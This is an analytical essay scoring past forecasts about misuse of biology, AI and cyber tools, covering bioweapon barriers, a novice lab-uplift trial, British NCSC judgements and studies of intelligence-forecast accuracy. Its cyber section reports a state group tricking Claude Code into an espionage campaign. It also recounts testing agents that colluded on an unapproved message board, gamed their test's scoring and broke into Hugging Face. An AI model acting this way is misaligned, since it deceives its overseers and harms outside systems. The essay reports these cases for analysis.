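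The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objected that the commission, in a report of more than 100 pages, never explained how it had arrived at its odds, except to say that it had talked to many experts. Jane Harman, who chaired a House subcommittee on intelligence and terrorism, said it was "time to retire the fear card". The commission wanted Congress to act on its recommendations, so it had a reason to open with an alarming number.

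Defenders of the forecast could point to its opening condition and argue that governments did act. However, in January 2010 the commission itself gave the American government an F for its readiness to respond quickly to a biological attack. The forecast could never have been wrong if any improvement was enough to meet its opening condition.

Even if the commission's "more likely than not" meant only 51 per cent, the lowest reading, its forecast did worse than that of a rival who gave the same event 5 per cent. After five years without the event, a reader who began undecided between the two would be 66 per cent confident in the rival (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.49)). Two quiet decades moved the reader of Lugar's survey about as far. The commission's false alarm is therefore more informative than the survey's forecast, which is still unresolved, but it is only one forecast.

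### Why has there been no attack?

One explanation is that biological weapons are much harder to make than the agencies assumed. Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science policy who trained as a chemist, makes this argument in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She thinks intelligence analysts pay too much attention to equipment and published research and too little to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to pass on in writing.

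Vogel's best example is a polio virus made from scratch, which American scientists announced in 2002. The CIA cited this work the next year as a sign that the know-how for some advanced weapons already existed. Vogel interviewed scientists who knew the work and found that one step relied on skills the laboratory had built up over many years, and that it sometimes failed even in experienced hands. Someone with only the published article would have lacked those skills.

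In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, among others, and found that teams needed stable membership, competent managers and the freedom to discuss their failures, as well as money and trained scientists. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff needed several years to get the process working, even though they had the written procedures and experienced colleagues from older plants.

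Terrorists face the same difficulties without a state's resources. They also have to work in secret, which makes it harder for them to learn from each other or ask an outsider for help. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. It released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the cult had used a harmless strain from an animal vaccine.

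Others believe the danger is real and growing, and that controls and luck have held it off so far. The need for tacit knowledge does not stop people who already have it, and if the FBI was right about Ivins, one of them carried out the most damaging biological attack of the century. Skills that were once rare also become common as companies sell ready-made kits and do difficult laboratory work for customers. In 2017 a Canadian team revealed that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered by post.

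In one of the starkest of these warnings, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in 2022 that he expected tens of thousands of skilled people to have access within a decade to the information they needed to start a pandemic on their own. Like the 1990 statement about keyboards, his warning is about what people would be able to do, so a decade without a deliberate pandemic would not refute it.

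The tacit-knowledge argument has better historical evidence, because researchers have studied programmes that struggled or failed. If controls and luck were the main reason for the lack of known misuse, police would probably have stopped at least a few plots involving engineered organisms. They have announced many ricin plots but none involving engineered organisms, though some could have been kept secret. However, the failures of the 1980s and 1990s are a weaker guide to what a small group could do with today's tools.

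Another, simpler reason is that most terrorists can kill people with guns, knives and vehicles, so they have little need to attempt anything so difficult. This fits what RAND wrote about drones in 2008. The Southport killer, for example, had made a biological poison but used a knife in his attack.

### A laboratory test with 153 novices

AI could weaken the tacit-knowledge argument if it can replace an experienced colleague. This seemed possible by early 2025. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. However, this result does not show that o3 could help a beginner at a laboratory bench.

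Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

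The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the participants worked with a harmless virus. They received goals and an inventory of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is too small to show whether AI helped or hindered them.

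AI did seem to help a little with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at keeping human cells alive, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through almost every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

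These results partly support Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. More than nine in ten participants failed, although they had free supplies, proper equipment and eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video can show techniques that are hard to describe. The models also made errors that beginners could not recognise, especially when the task required exact genetic sequences.

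The need for tacit knowledge was a high barrier, but nine novices completed the core tasks in a single summer without a human teacher. The researchers had expected cell culture to be especially hard to learn without one, but more than half of the people who had only the internet managed it.

The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because AI models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

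The result surprised most of the specialists who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
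| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, possibly because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 of them, and this was one trial.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent before the forecasters saw the trial's results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. A risk of 0.3 per cent every year would add up to about 3 per cent over a decade, far below the 32.6 per cent in Lugar's survey, but Lugar asked about a much smaller disaster. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed,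 their median estimate rose to 0.7 per cent.

### AI companies' judgements since the trial

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and AI companies have become more worried about their newer ones. OpenAI first applied its strictest biological safeguards in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It said it did so as a precaution, and had no definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

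Anthropic (2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, which concerns new weapons, if it can do the work of rare experts. By October 2026 Anthropic was treating even its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, and it used automatic filters to block dangerous requests.

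In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model had passed the lower threshold. It considered the risk of a catastrophe "low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place.

Anthropic has judged that these models fall short of the higher threshold, but in June 2026 it called this "a much less clear judgment" for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. Expert testers of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, found that it had trouble producing truly new ideas and made scientific mistakes that a non-specialist would miss.

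These judgements are compatible with the trial, because Anthropic's models have improved since the summer of 2025 and the company prefers to add safeguards too early rather than too late. But its conclusions rely heavily on the opinions of a few experts and on written or computer-based tests, and the trial showed that people can overestimate how much a model will help in a real laboratory. The best check would therefore be to repeat the trial with the models of late 2026.

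### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies instead of making it themselves, which gives the companies a chance to stop dangerous orders. They compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Several large suppliers agreed on common rules for this screening in 2009, and the American government published voluntary guidance the following year.

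Most countries still do not require screening by law, and some companies do not take part. In a test that MIT researchers ran with the FBI's knowledge and reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of a historical pandemic virus when they should have questioned the orders.

AI has also made screening harder, because it can redesign a harmful protein so that its genetic sequence no longer looks familiar. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software missed many such designs. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and the improved programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

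In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

It is hard to say how much screening has contributed to the lack of known attempts at misuse. No company or police force has publicly described stopping a terrorist this way. Screening may have discouraged people from trying, but a shortage of people with the skill to use the DNA could also explain why no attempts are known.

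## How have recent dated forecasts about AI and cyber attacks fared?

Unlike James Clapper's 2016 warning about genome editing, British officials' later forecasts about AI and cyber attacks include dates and likelihoods. Some of those dates have already passed.

The UK government released the earliest of these, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, in October 2023. The government said the paper drew partly on intelligence assessments, so it just about counts as an agency forecast. Two later papers came from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that defends Britain against computer attacks. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Tech Monitor reported that Pat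 McFadden, the minister who presented the 2025 paper, described it as a declassified intelligence assessment.

### Probabilities, dates and kinds of attacker

All three papers use the official British scale, on which "unlikely" means 25 to 35 per cent, and give the year their forecasts apply to.

The January 2024 paper has a table that divides attackers into three groups by skill: the most capable states; other states, organised criminals and companies that sell hacking tools to governments; and novices, such as hacktivists (people who hack for political reasons). For each group, NCSC estimated how much AI would help at different stages of an attack. It expected novices to gain most in phishing, which means tricking people with fake messages, but to get no help in moving through a network once inside. It expected organised criminals to get only "minimal uplift" in writing malicious software.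 Separate estimates are more useful than a single national warning, because a small shop mostly has to worry about novices and a defence ministry about states.

The forecasts' end dates are imprecise. "To 2025" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, and the UK government also wrote of "the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025. NCSC's forecast was also conditional on there being no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as a whole. The UK government's prediction that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge is very hard to prove wrong.

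### How the main judgements scored

The table covers nine judgements, with outcomes up to early December 2026. As before, an "unlikely" misuse that did not happen counts as an open case.

| Paper | Judgement | Probability | Horizon | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Weaker attackers manage attacks that were once beyond them | Almost certain | 2025 | A seemingly unskilled criminal in Britain sold ransomware made with Claude | Hit |
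| October 2023 | AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely | 2025 | No known case by the end of 2025 | Open case |
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Two years | NCSC reported that criminals were using AI in this way | Hit |
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI | Unlikely | Before 2025 | The best-known early case came in September 2025 | Open case |
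| May 2025 | More states and other groups get AI hacking tools | Highly likely | 2027 | Spies, criminals and activists were all using them by August 2026 | Hit |
| May 2025 | Only highly capable states can use AI to the full in advanced attacks | None given | "Near-term" | Criminals and at least one activist soon ran large campaigns too | Partial hit |
| May 2025 | Attacks on systems without the latest security fixes increase | Almost certain | 2027 | Experts had not seen a rise to match the number of newly found flaws by November 2026 | Open case |
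| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag | Realistic possibility | 2027 | Too early to judge | Open case |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 2027 | AI did most of the work in several campaigns, but people still directed them | Open case |

Of the nine forecasts, three have come true, one has partly come true and five remain undecided. None has proved wrong so far. The three that came true were fairly safe forecasts. NCSC wrote in January 2024 that attackers of every kind were already using AI, so it was mostly predicting that an existing trend would continue.

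The evidence that the forecast about volume and impact came true is also weak. NCSC (2024) reported in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase both, but the agency was assessing its own forecast. In the January paper, it had written that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would "indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI. Attacks can increase for many other reasons, and nobody knows how many there would have been without AI.

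The clearest error was in a partly correct forecast from May 2025, when NCSC expected only highly capable states to be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 a hacktivist using stolen access to AI models, several criminals and a state spy had each kept up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic thought such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. NCSC was right that states would use AI this way, but other attackers caught up quickly. Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they do not show how common such attackers are.

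One judgement from October 2023 is too vague for the table. The UK government wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using AI to create novel malicious software by 2025. "Less likely" is not on the official scale and could mean almost any probability. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malicious software and other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That figure doesn't settle whether the judgement was right, because it doesn't show how much of the software was novel or whether it worked.

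### Has anyone carried out a fully automated attack?

The boldest judgement in the May 2025 paper was that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were "unlikely to 2027". NCSC added that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". The two statements are slightly inconsistent, because "unlikely" leaves some chance that attackers won't need to. The paper also does not define "advanced" or specify whether an attack is fully automated if a person picks the target and a machine does everything else.

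A difficult case arose within months, when Anthropic detected a spying campaign in mid-September 2025 that it attributed, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had tricked Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into attacking about thirty companies and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. The model also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords, and Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to full automation.

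Read literally, NCSC's judgement was correct, and the agency had also predicted that people and machines would work as a team. But it had described attackers experimenting with automating "elements" of an attack, which suggests a smaller share than the 80 to 90 per cent Anthropic estimated. Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with its model.

NCSC's reasoning in 2024 fared worse than its conclusion. It had argued that advanced uses of AI would depend on good training data, which few attackers had. The spies instead used a product that anyone could buy. NCSC had partly corrected this by May 2025, when it expected most attackers other than the leading states to use or adapt existing models.

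In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better than earlier models at finding security flaws. Anthropic instead gave it to selected organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI. Mythos became the first model to complete every step of AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a network, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The attack was end-to-end but hardly advanced, since the simulated network was small and weakly defended and nobody was trying to stop the attack. It was also a test rather than misuse. In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking with Mythos or its other most capable models. Restricting access may have helped, in which case the forecast held up partly because Anthropic acted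 on the danger.

The closest thing to a fully automated attack so far happened in July 2026 and had no human attacker. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated with two METR staff. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat. Some 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

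According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and focused on a single week of activity. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how much security was damaged, so it is hard to judge how advanced the attack was.

The attack came 14 months after NCSC's paper, and on a strict reading it could count as the "unlikely" event. But NCSC was writing about spies and criminals who use AI, and nobody had ordered this attack, so it seems fairer to leave the case open. Even if it counts, one such event would not show that NCSC was wrong to call it unlikely.

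None of the three papers described AI agents that attack a company on their own initiative. However, a discussion paper that the UK government published alongside the October 2023 forecast covered the wider danger of losing control over AI (UK government, 2023).

### Europol's list of 2023

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Europol published the results of workshops in which its specialists tried out criminal uses of the chatbot. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists uses that worked, including phishing, imitating a particular person's writing style, fake support for fraudulent investments, propaganda and simple malicious programs. All of them still worked when the specialists repeated their checks on OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4.

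Europol gave no probabilities or dates and called its examples "by no means exhaustive". Many of these examples have come true. Europol's April 2026 report found that criminals were increasingly using AI to tailor their deceptions, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy*. But the predictions took little foresight, because Europol's staff had just seen ChatGPT do most of these things.

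The main forecast in Europol's March 2023 paper on ChatGPT was that "dark LLMs", chatbots built or altered to help criminals, "may become a key criminal business model". Sellers were advertising one called WormGPT by July 2023, but there is little public evidence that such chatbots became a key business, so the forecast was only partly right. Many criminals instead tricked ordinary chatbots into helping them, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected in its 2025 paper.

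Europol also wrote that skilled criminals could use AI to "refine or even automate" their methods, seven months before the British government raised the possibility of automation. But Europol gave no timeframe, so police could not tell how soon to prepare. The British paper put the chance of full automation by 2025 at no more than about a third, a forecast that police could use for planning and anyone could later check. Europol's list was still a reasonable first response to a new product, and police forces received a longer version that the public has not seen.

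### Errors of timing

The British papers have mostly been right about the kind of misuse. In 2024 and 2025, the NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, told Sky News in April 2026 that new models were "not finding new attacks" (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*). The Hugging Face break-in is the main exception, because of who carried it out.

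Timing has been harder to predict. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Models would take 24 months to manage tasks eight times as long at the earlier rate, and about 14 months at the later one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

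The harm, however, may be arriving later than some officials suggested. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement about AI and cyber attacks. The agencies expected the risk to rise over the coming months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). By November software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, including over a thousand in a single month in Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. But Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws. Horne still expected such a rise within months.

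The forecasts for 2027 will soon be ready to score, although "to 2027", like "to 2025", could mean the beginning or the end of the year. NCSC has already made forecasts for 2028. In June 2026 it judged that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports a November warning from NCSC that Britain would likely face AI attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028. The headline of NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, left out the word "likely".

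How bold the infrastructure forecast is depends on what counts as an AI attack. According to Anthropic, criminals who used Claude had already broken into an energy company and claimed that they could control car chargers in customers' homes. The forecast is easy if a similar break-in at a British company would fulfil it, but much bolder if AI has to carry out most of the attack and the attack has to cut off electricity or water.

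## How accurate are intelligence forecasts when someone counts?

The nine British judgements about AI are too few to show whether events called "unlikely" happen as often as the official scale implies. Testing that requires scoring hundreds of forecasts. A few researchers have done this, mostly with forecasts about politics and war rather than crime.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

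Suppose an analyst forecasts ten events, giving five an 80 per cent chance and five a 20 per cent chance. Four of the first five happen, and one of the second five. Her calibration, the match between her probabilities and how often the events happen, is perfect. Her discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, is good but not perfect, because she gave an 80 per cent chance to one event that didn't happen and a 20 per cent chance to one that did.

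A colleague who said 50 per cent every time would also be perfectly calibrated, since five of the ten events happened. But his forecasts would have no discrimination, so nobody could use them to decide which events to prepare for.

The Brier score, which a meteorologist devised for weather forecasts, reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

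Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability written as a fraction, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The analyst was off by 0.2 eight times and by 0.8 twice, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16.

| Forecaster | First five events | Other five events | Calibration | Brier score |
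|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst | 80% | 20% | Perfect | 0.16 |
| Colleague who always says 50% | 50% | 50% | Perfect | 0.25 |
| Overconfident forecaster | 100% | 0% | Too extreme | 0.20 |
| Underconfident forecaster | 60% | 40% | Too cautious | 0.20 |

The last two forecasters separate the events exactly as well as the analyst does, and score worse only because they are less well calibrated. Scores also depend on how hard the events are to predict. Someone who forecasts a 1 per cent chance of rain every day in a desert will get an excellent score without any skill.

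### Fifteen Canadian analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit that covers the Middle East and Africa. Fifteen analysts wrote them between March 2005 and December 2011. In a typical forecast, an analyst judged it very unlikely, a 1 in 10 chance, that either of two countries would start a war in the next six months.

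In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a number on a nine-step scale from 0/10 to 10/10, but readers of the finished reports never saw these numbers. David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, recalls in Policy Options that analysts used the numbers as a reminder of what their words were supposed to mean. His co-author, Alan Barnes, was already checking the forecasts against events when the two met.

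The reports contained 3,881 judgements. Mandel and Barnes set aside explanations of past events and forecasts that began with an "if", which left 2,315. They then dropped 372 that had no numerical probability because they used words like "could" or "might", another 381 with unclear outcomes, and 48 for smaller reasons, such as missing data. Two outside experts judged the outcomes and agreed on 90 per cent of a sample of 50 that both checked.

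The analysts' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, where lower is better. Giving every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happened overall, would have scored 0.240. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50 per cent to an event that happened or below 50 per cent to one that didn't.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. The best simple correction was to raise every 75 per cent forecast to 90 and every 90 to 100, with similar changes at the low end. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But Mandel and Barnes tested the correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, and they warned other agencies to study their own records before copying it. The analysts were most cautious about hard questions and those that mattered most to policy. Managers reviewed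 every forecast, and analysts who have to defend a judgement to a sceptical boss may prefer to understate their confidence.

Senior analysts, mostly those with more than four years in the unit, were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. If someone picked at random one event that happened and one that didn't, a senior analyst would have given the higher probability to the event that happened about 95 per cent of the time, and a junior analyst about 91 per cent. Experience made no clear difference to underconfidence.

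Leaving out the vague forecasts might have made the unit look more accurate than it was, so Mandel and Barnes added back the ones without numbers, counting each as a 50 per cent forecast. The Brier score worsened only to 0.097.

Mandel and Barnes then enlarged the sample to 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), translating words such as "likely" into numbers. Accuracy was again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. They also tested whether the topics had simply been easy. The reports' most prominent judgements were as accurate as the rest, and forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent, presumably the easy ones, were worse than the others at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. These results make easy topics a less likely explanation for the accuracy. A more basic problem with the sample is that 1,609 of the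 forecasts, or 44 per cent, were too imprecise to score.

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about ten years of this Canadian work. It also found that the forecasts lost a substantial part of their accuracy when readers relied on their own interpretation of words like "likely" instead of the meaning the analysts intended. Sherman Kent had noticed the same problem in 1951.

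### A prediction market inside American intelligence

American agencies have run a prediction market on a classified network, where staff bet points rather than money on future events. The price of a bet serves as the group's estimate of how likely the event is. Thousands of people have joined, and several hundred take part often.

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared this market's forecasts with those in 41 respected intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014. They posted 99 questions drawn from the reports on the market. Because the reports used words rather than numbers, five experienced analysts read them and wrote down the probability each report seemed to imply.

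The market's forecasts were off by 30 percentage points on average, and the reports' by 42. The market also had newer information, because the questions were posted at least 13 days after a report came out. But the market's lead was smallest on the questions with the longest delay, which suggests that newer information was not the main reason for the lead.

Both the reports and the market were poorly calibrated. Of the 24 events that the reports seemed to put at around 70 per cent, only eight happened. The market did no better in that range, where four of 15 events happened.

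Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the comparison measured the five readers more than the reports. Each reader made a personal forecast before reading a report, and these forecasts correlated fairly strongly with the ones the same reader then attributed to the report. The readers' personal forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, practically the same as the market's 0.188, while the forecasts they attributed to the reports scored 0.252. Mandel argued that if five people working alone could match the market, the result was poor evidence for the wisdom of crowds.

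The correlation alone does not prove Mandel's point, because a reader's own view and an accurate reading of the report would both tend to match the facts. But he is right that the study can't separate bad forecasts from unclear writing. Unclear writing is also a serious problem in itself. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points, and a minister would presumably have had the same trouble interpreting it.

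The market's performance is also less impressive because only about 18 of the 99 events happened, judging by the calibration figures. Someone who gave every event a 0% chance would have been off by about 18 percentage points on average, less than either the market or the reports. That measure favours extreme answers, but even on the Brier score this forecaster would have roughly tied with the market.

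*Assessing the Accuracy of Norwegian Expert Predictions on the War in Ukraine* (2024), from Norway's defence research institute, FFI, scored predictions that experts had made in the media. According to FFI, always predicting "no change" would have been right about 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the experts were.

### Counts from 2025

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officers and civilian officials at military colleges in North America and Europe. The participants estimated the chance that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some of the statements were about the future.

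These officials were badly overconfident. Statements they considered 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question. They were more overconfident about the future than about the present. They also tended to favour the claim they were given. When half of a group judged one claim and the other half judged its exact opposite, the two average probabilities usually added to more than 100 per cent.

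Friedman measured quick answers to a survey, whereas the Canadian forecasts had gone through research, consultation and a manager's review, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The two studies suggest that review makes a large difference, although they tested different people on different questions. A small police unit's hurried bulletin may be more like Friedman's survey answers than the Canadian forecasts. Two minutes of reading about earlier groups' overconfidence improved the average score of Friedman's officials from 0.291 to 0.274, which was still worse than always answering 50 per cent.

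In a smaller study, *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) could score only 105 of the 248 archived reports from a course for Dutch military analysts. They excluded 92 that described a situation but made no prediction. More rigorous reports were more often right about whether an event would happen, but rigour was only weakly linked to the accuracy of the probabilities. The trainees also made many "50–50" forecasts, which tended to rest on poorer work.

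### Military technology 20 to 30 years ahead

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. The predictions came from a magazine article, a think tank's report, a book, a US Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Few of these count as agency forecasts, but they show how far ahead people can predict a technology.

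Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the Army's research laboratory, extracted 81 statements, such as one that robotic ground vehicles would act as scouts, and asked ten senior Army scientists to score them. A statement counted as true if someone, anywhere in the world, had fully tested such a system, offered it for sale or used it in the field, even as an experiment. The scientists could also give partial credit.

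The average score was 76 per cent. It rises to 81 per cent if every statement that was at least half true counts as correct, and to 89 per cent if a forecast only had to identify a line of research that was still promising. Statements about sensors, computers and communications averaged 87 per cent, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 65 per cent. An earlier review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 had found a similar gap, perhaps because computing was already improving steadily.

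The 76 per cent is hard to interpret because of how Kott and Perconti treated caveats. Where an author had written that a technology was possible by 2020 if research went well, they changed this to a plain statement that it would exist by 2020. The author then got full credit if it existed by that date and none if it didn't, despite having only called it possible. Assuming that the hedged statements came true about as often as the others, the change raised more scores than it lowered. It also made calibration impossible to measure, because authors who meant 50 per cent by "possible" (too cautious) and authors who meant 95 per cent (overconfident) would get the same 76 per cent.

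Timing matters even more. Kott and Perconti cite another study in which only 14 per cent of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. In that study, a 20-year forecast succeeded only if the development arrived within six years of the predicted date, whereas Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020. Much of the difference between 14 per cent and their 76 per cent may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting when a technology will arrive, rather than whether it will.

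### The official reports on 2015 and 2020

In 2000, the National Intelligence Council, which wrote long-range assessments for the American intelligence agencies, published a *Global Trends* report forecasting the world of 2015. In 2004 it published another for 2020. Pavgi's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* and Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* compare the forecasts with what happened. Both reports are mostly about politics and economics. The table covers the main points on technology.

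| Report | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | American infrastructure becomes a more attractive target for computer attacks | Iranian hackers flooded American banks' websites from 2011 | Hit |
| 2000 | Information technology helps terrorists form looser international networks | Islamic State recruited worldwide online | Hit |
| 2000 | Enemies will seek to use new weapons such as directed energy against American forces | No known attack by the end of 2014 | False alarm |
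| 2000 | Iraq could test a missile able to reach the United States | It never did | Open case |
| 2004 | North Korea has missiles able to reach the United States "well before 2020" | It tested missiles with that range in 2017 | Hit |
| 2004 | In one scenario, a new caliphate wins followers online | Islamic State declared one in 2014, but the scenario imagined a fairly moderate young preacher | Partial hit |
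| 2004 | Nothing on Russian interference in elections | Russia interfered in the American election of 2016 | Miss |

Journalists picked out these passages, so the share that proved correct does not measure the accuracy of the full reports. David Gordon, a main author of the first report, told Pavgi that it explored likely and possible changes and was not a set of predictions. He also said combining technological change with political trends was one of the hardest parts of the work. In 2000, the council admitted that it did not know how quickly terrorists or hostile states would learn to use cyber weapons.

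### Why these results do not carry over to misuse

The Canadian analysts forecast what known governments and armed groups would do, usually within a year. They could study the leaders' past behaviour, and they soon found out whether their forecasts were right. Someone who warned in 2003 about engineered diseases had neither advantage, because the attacker might be a person nobody had heard of, using a tool that did not exist yet, and the warning might take decades to test.

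Misuse forecasts are also vaguer. Mandel and Barnes would have had to exclude many of the public warnings about drones, cryptocurrency and biology. The warnings that include both a probability and a deadline are too few for a meaningful Brier score.

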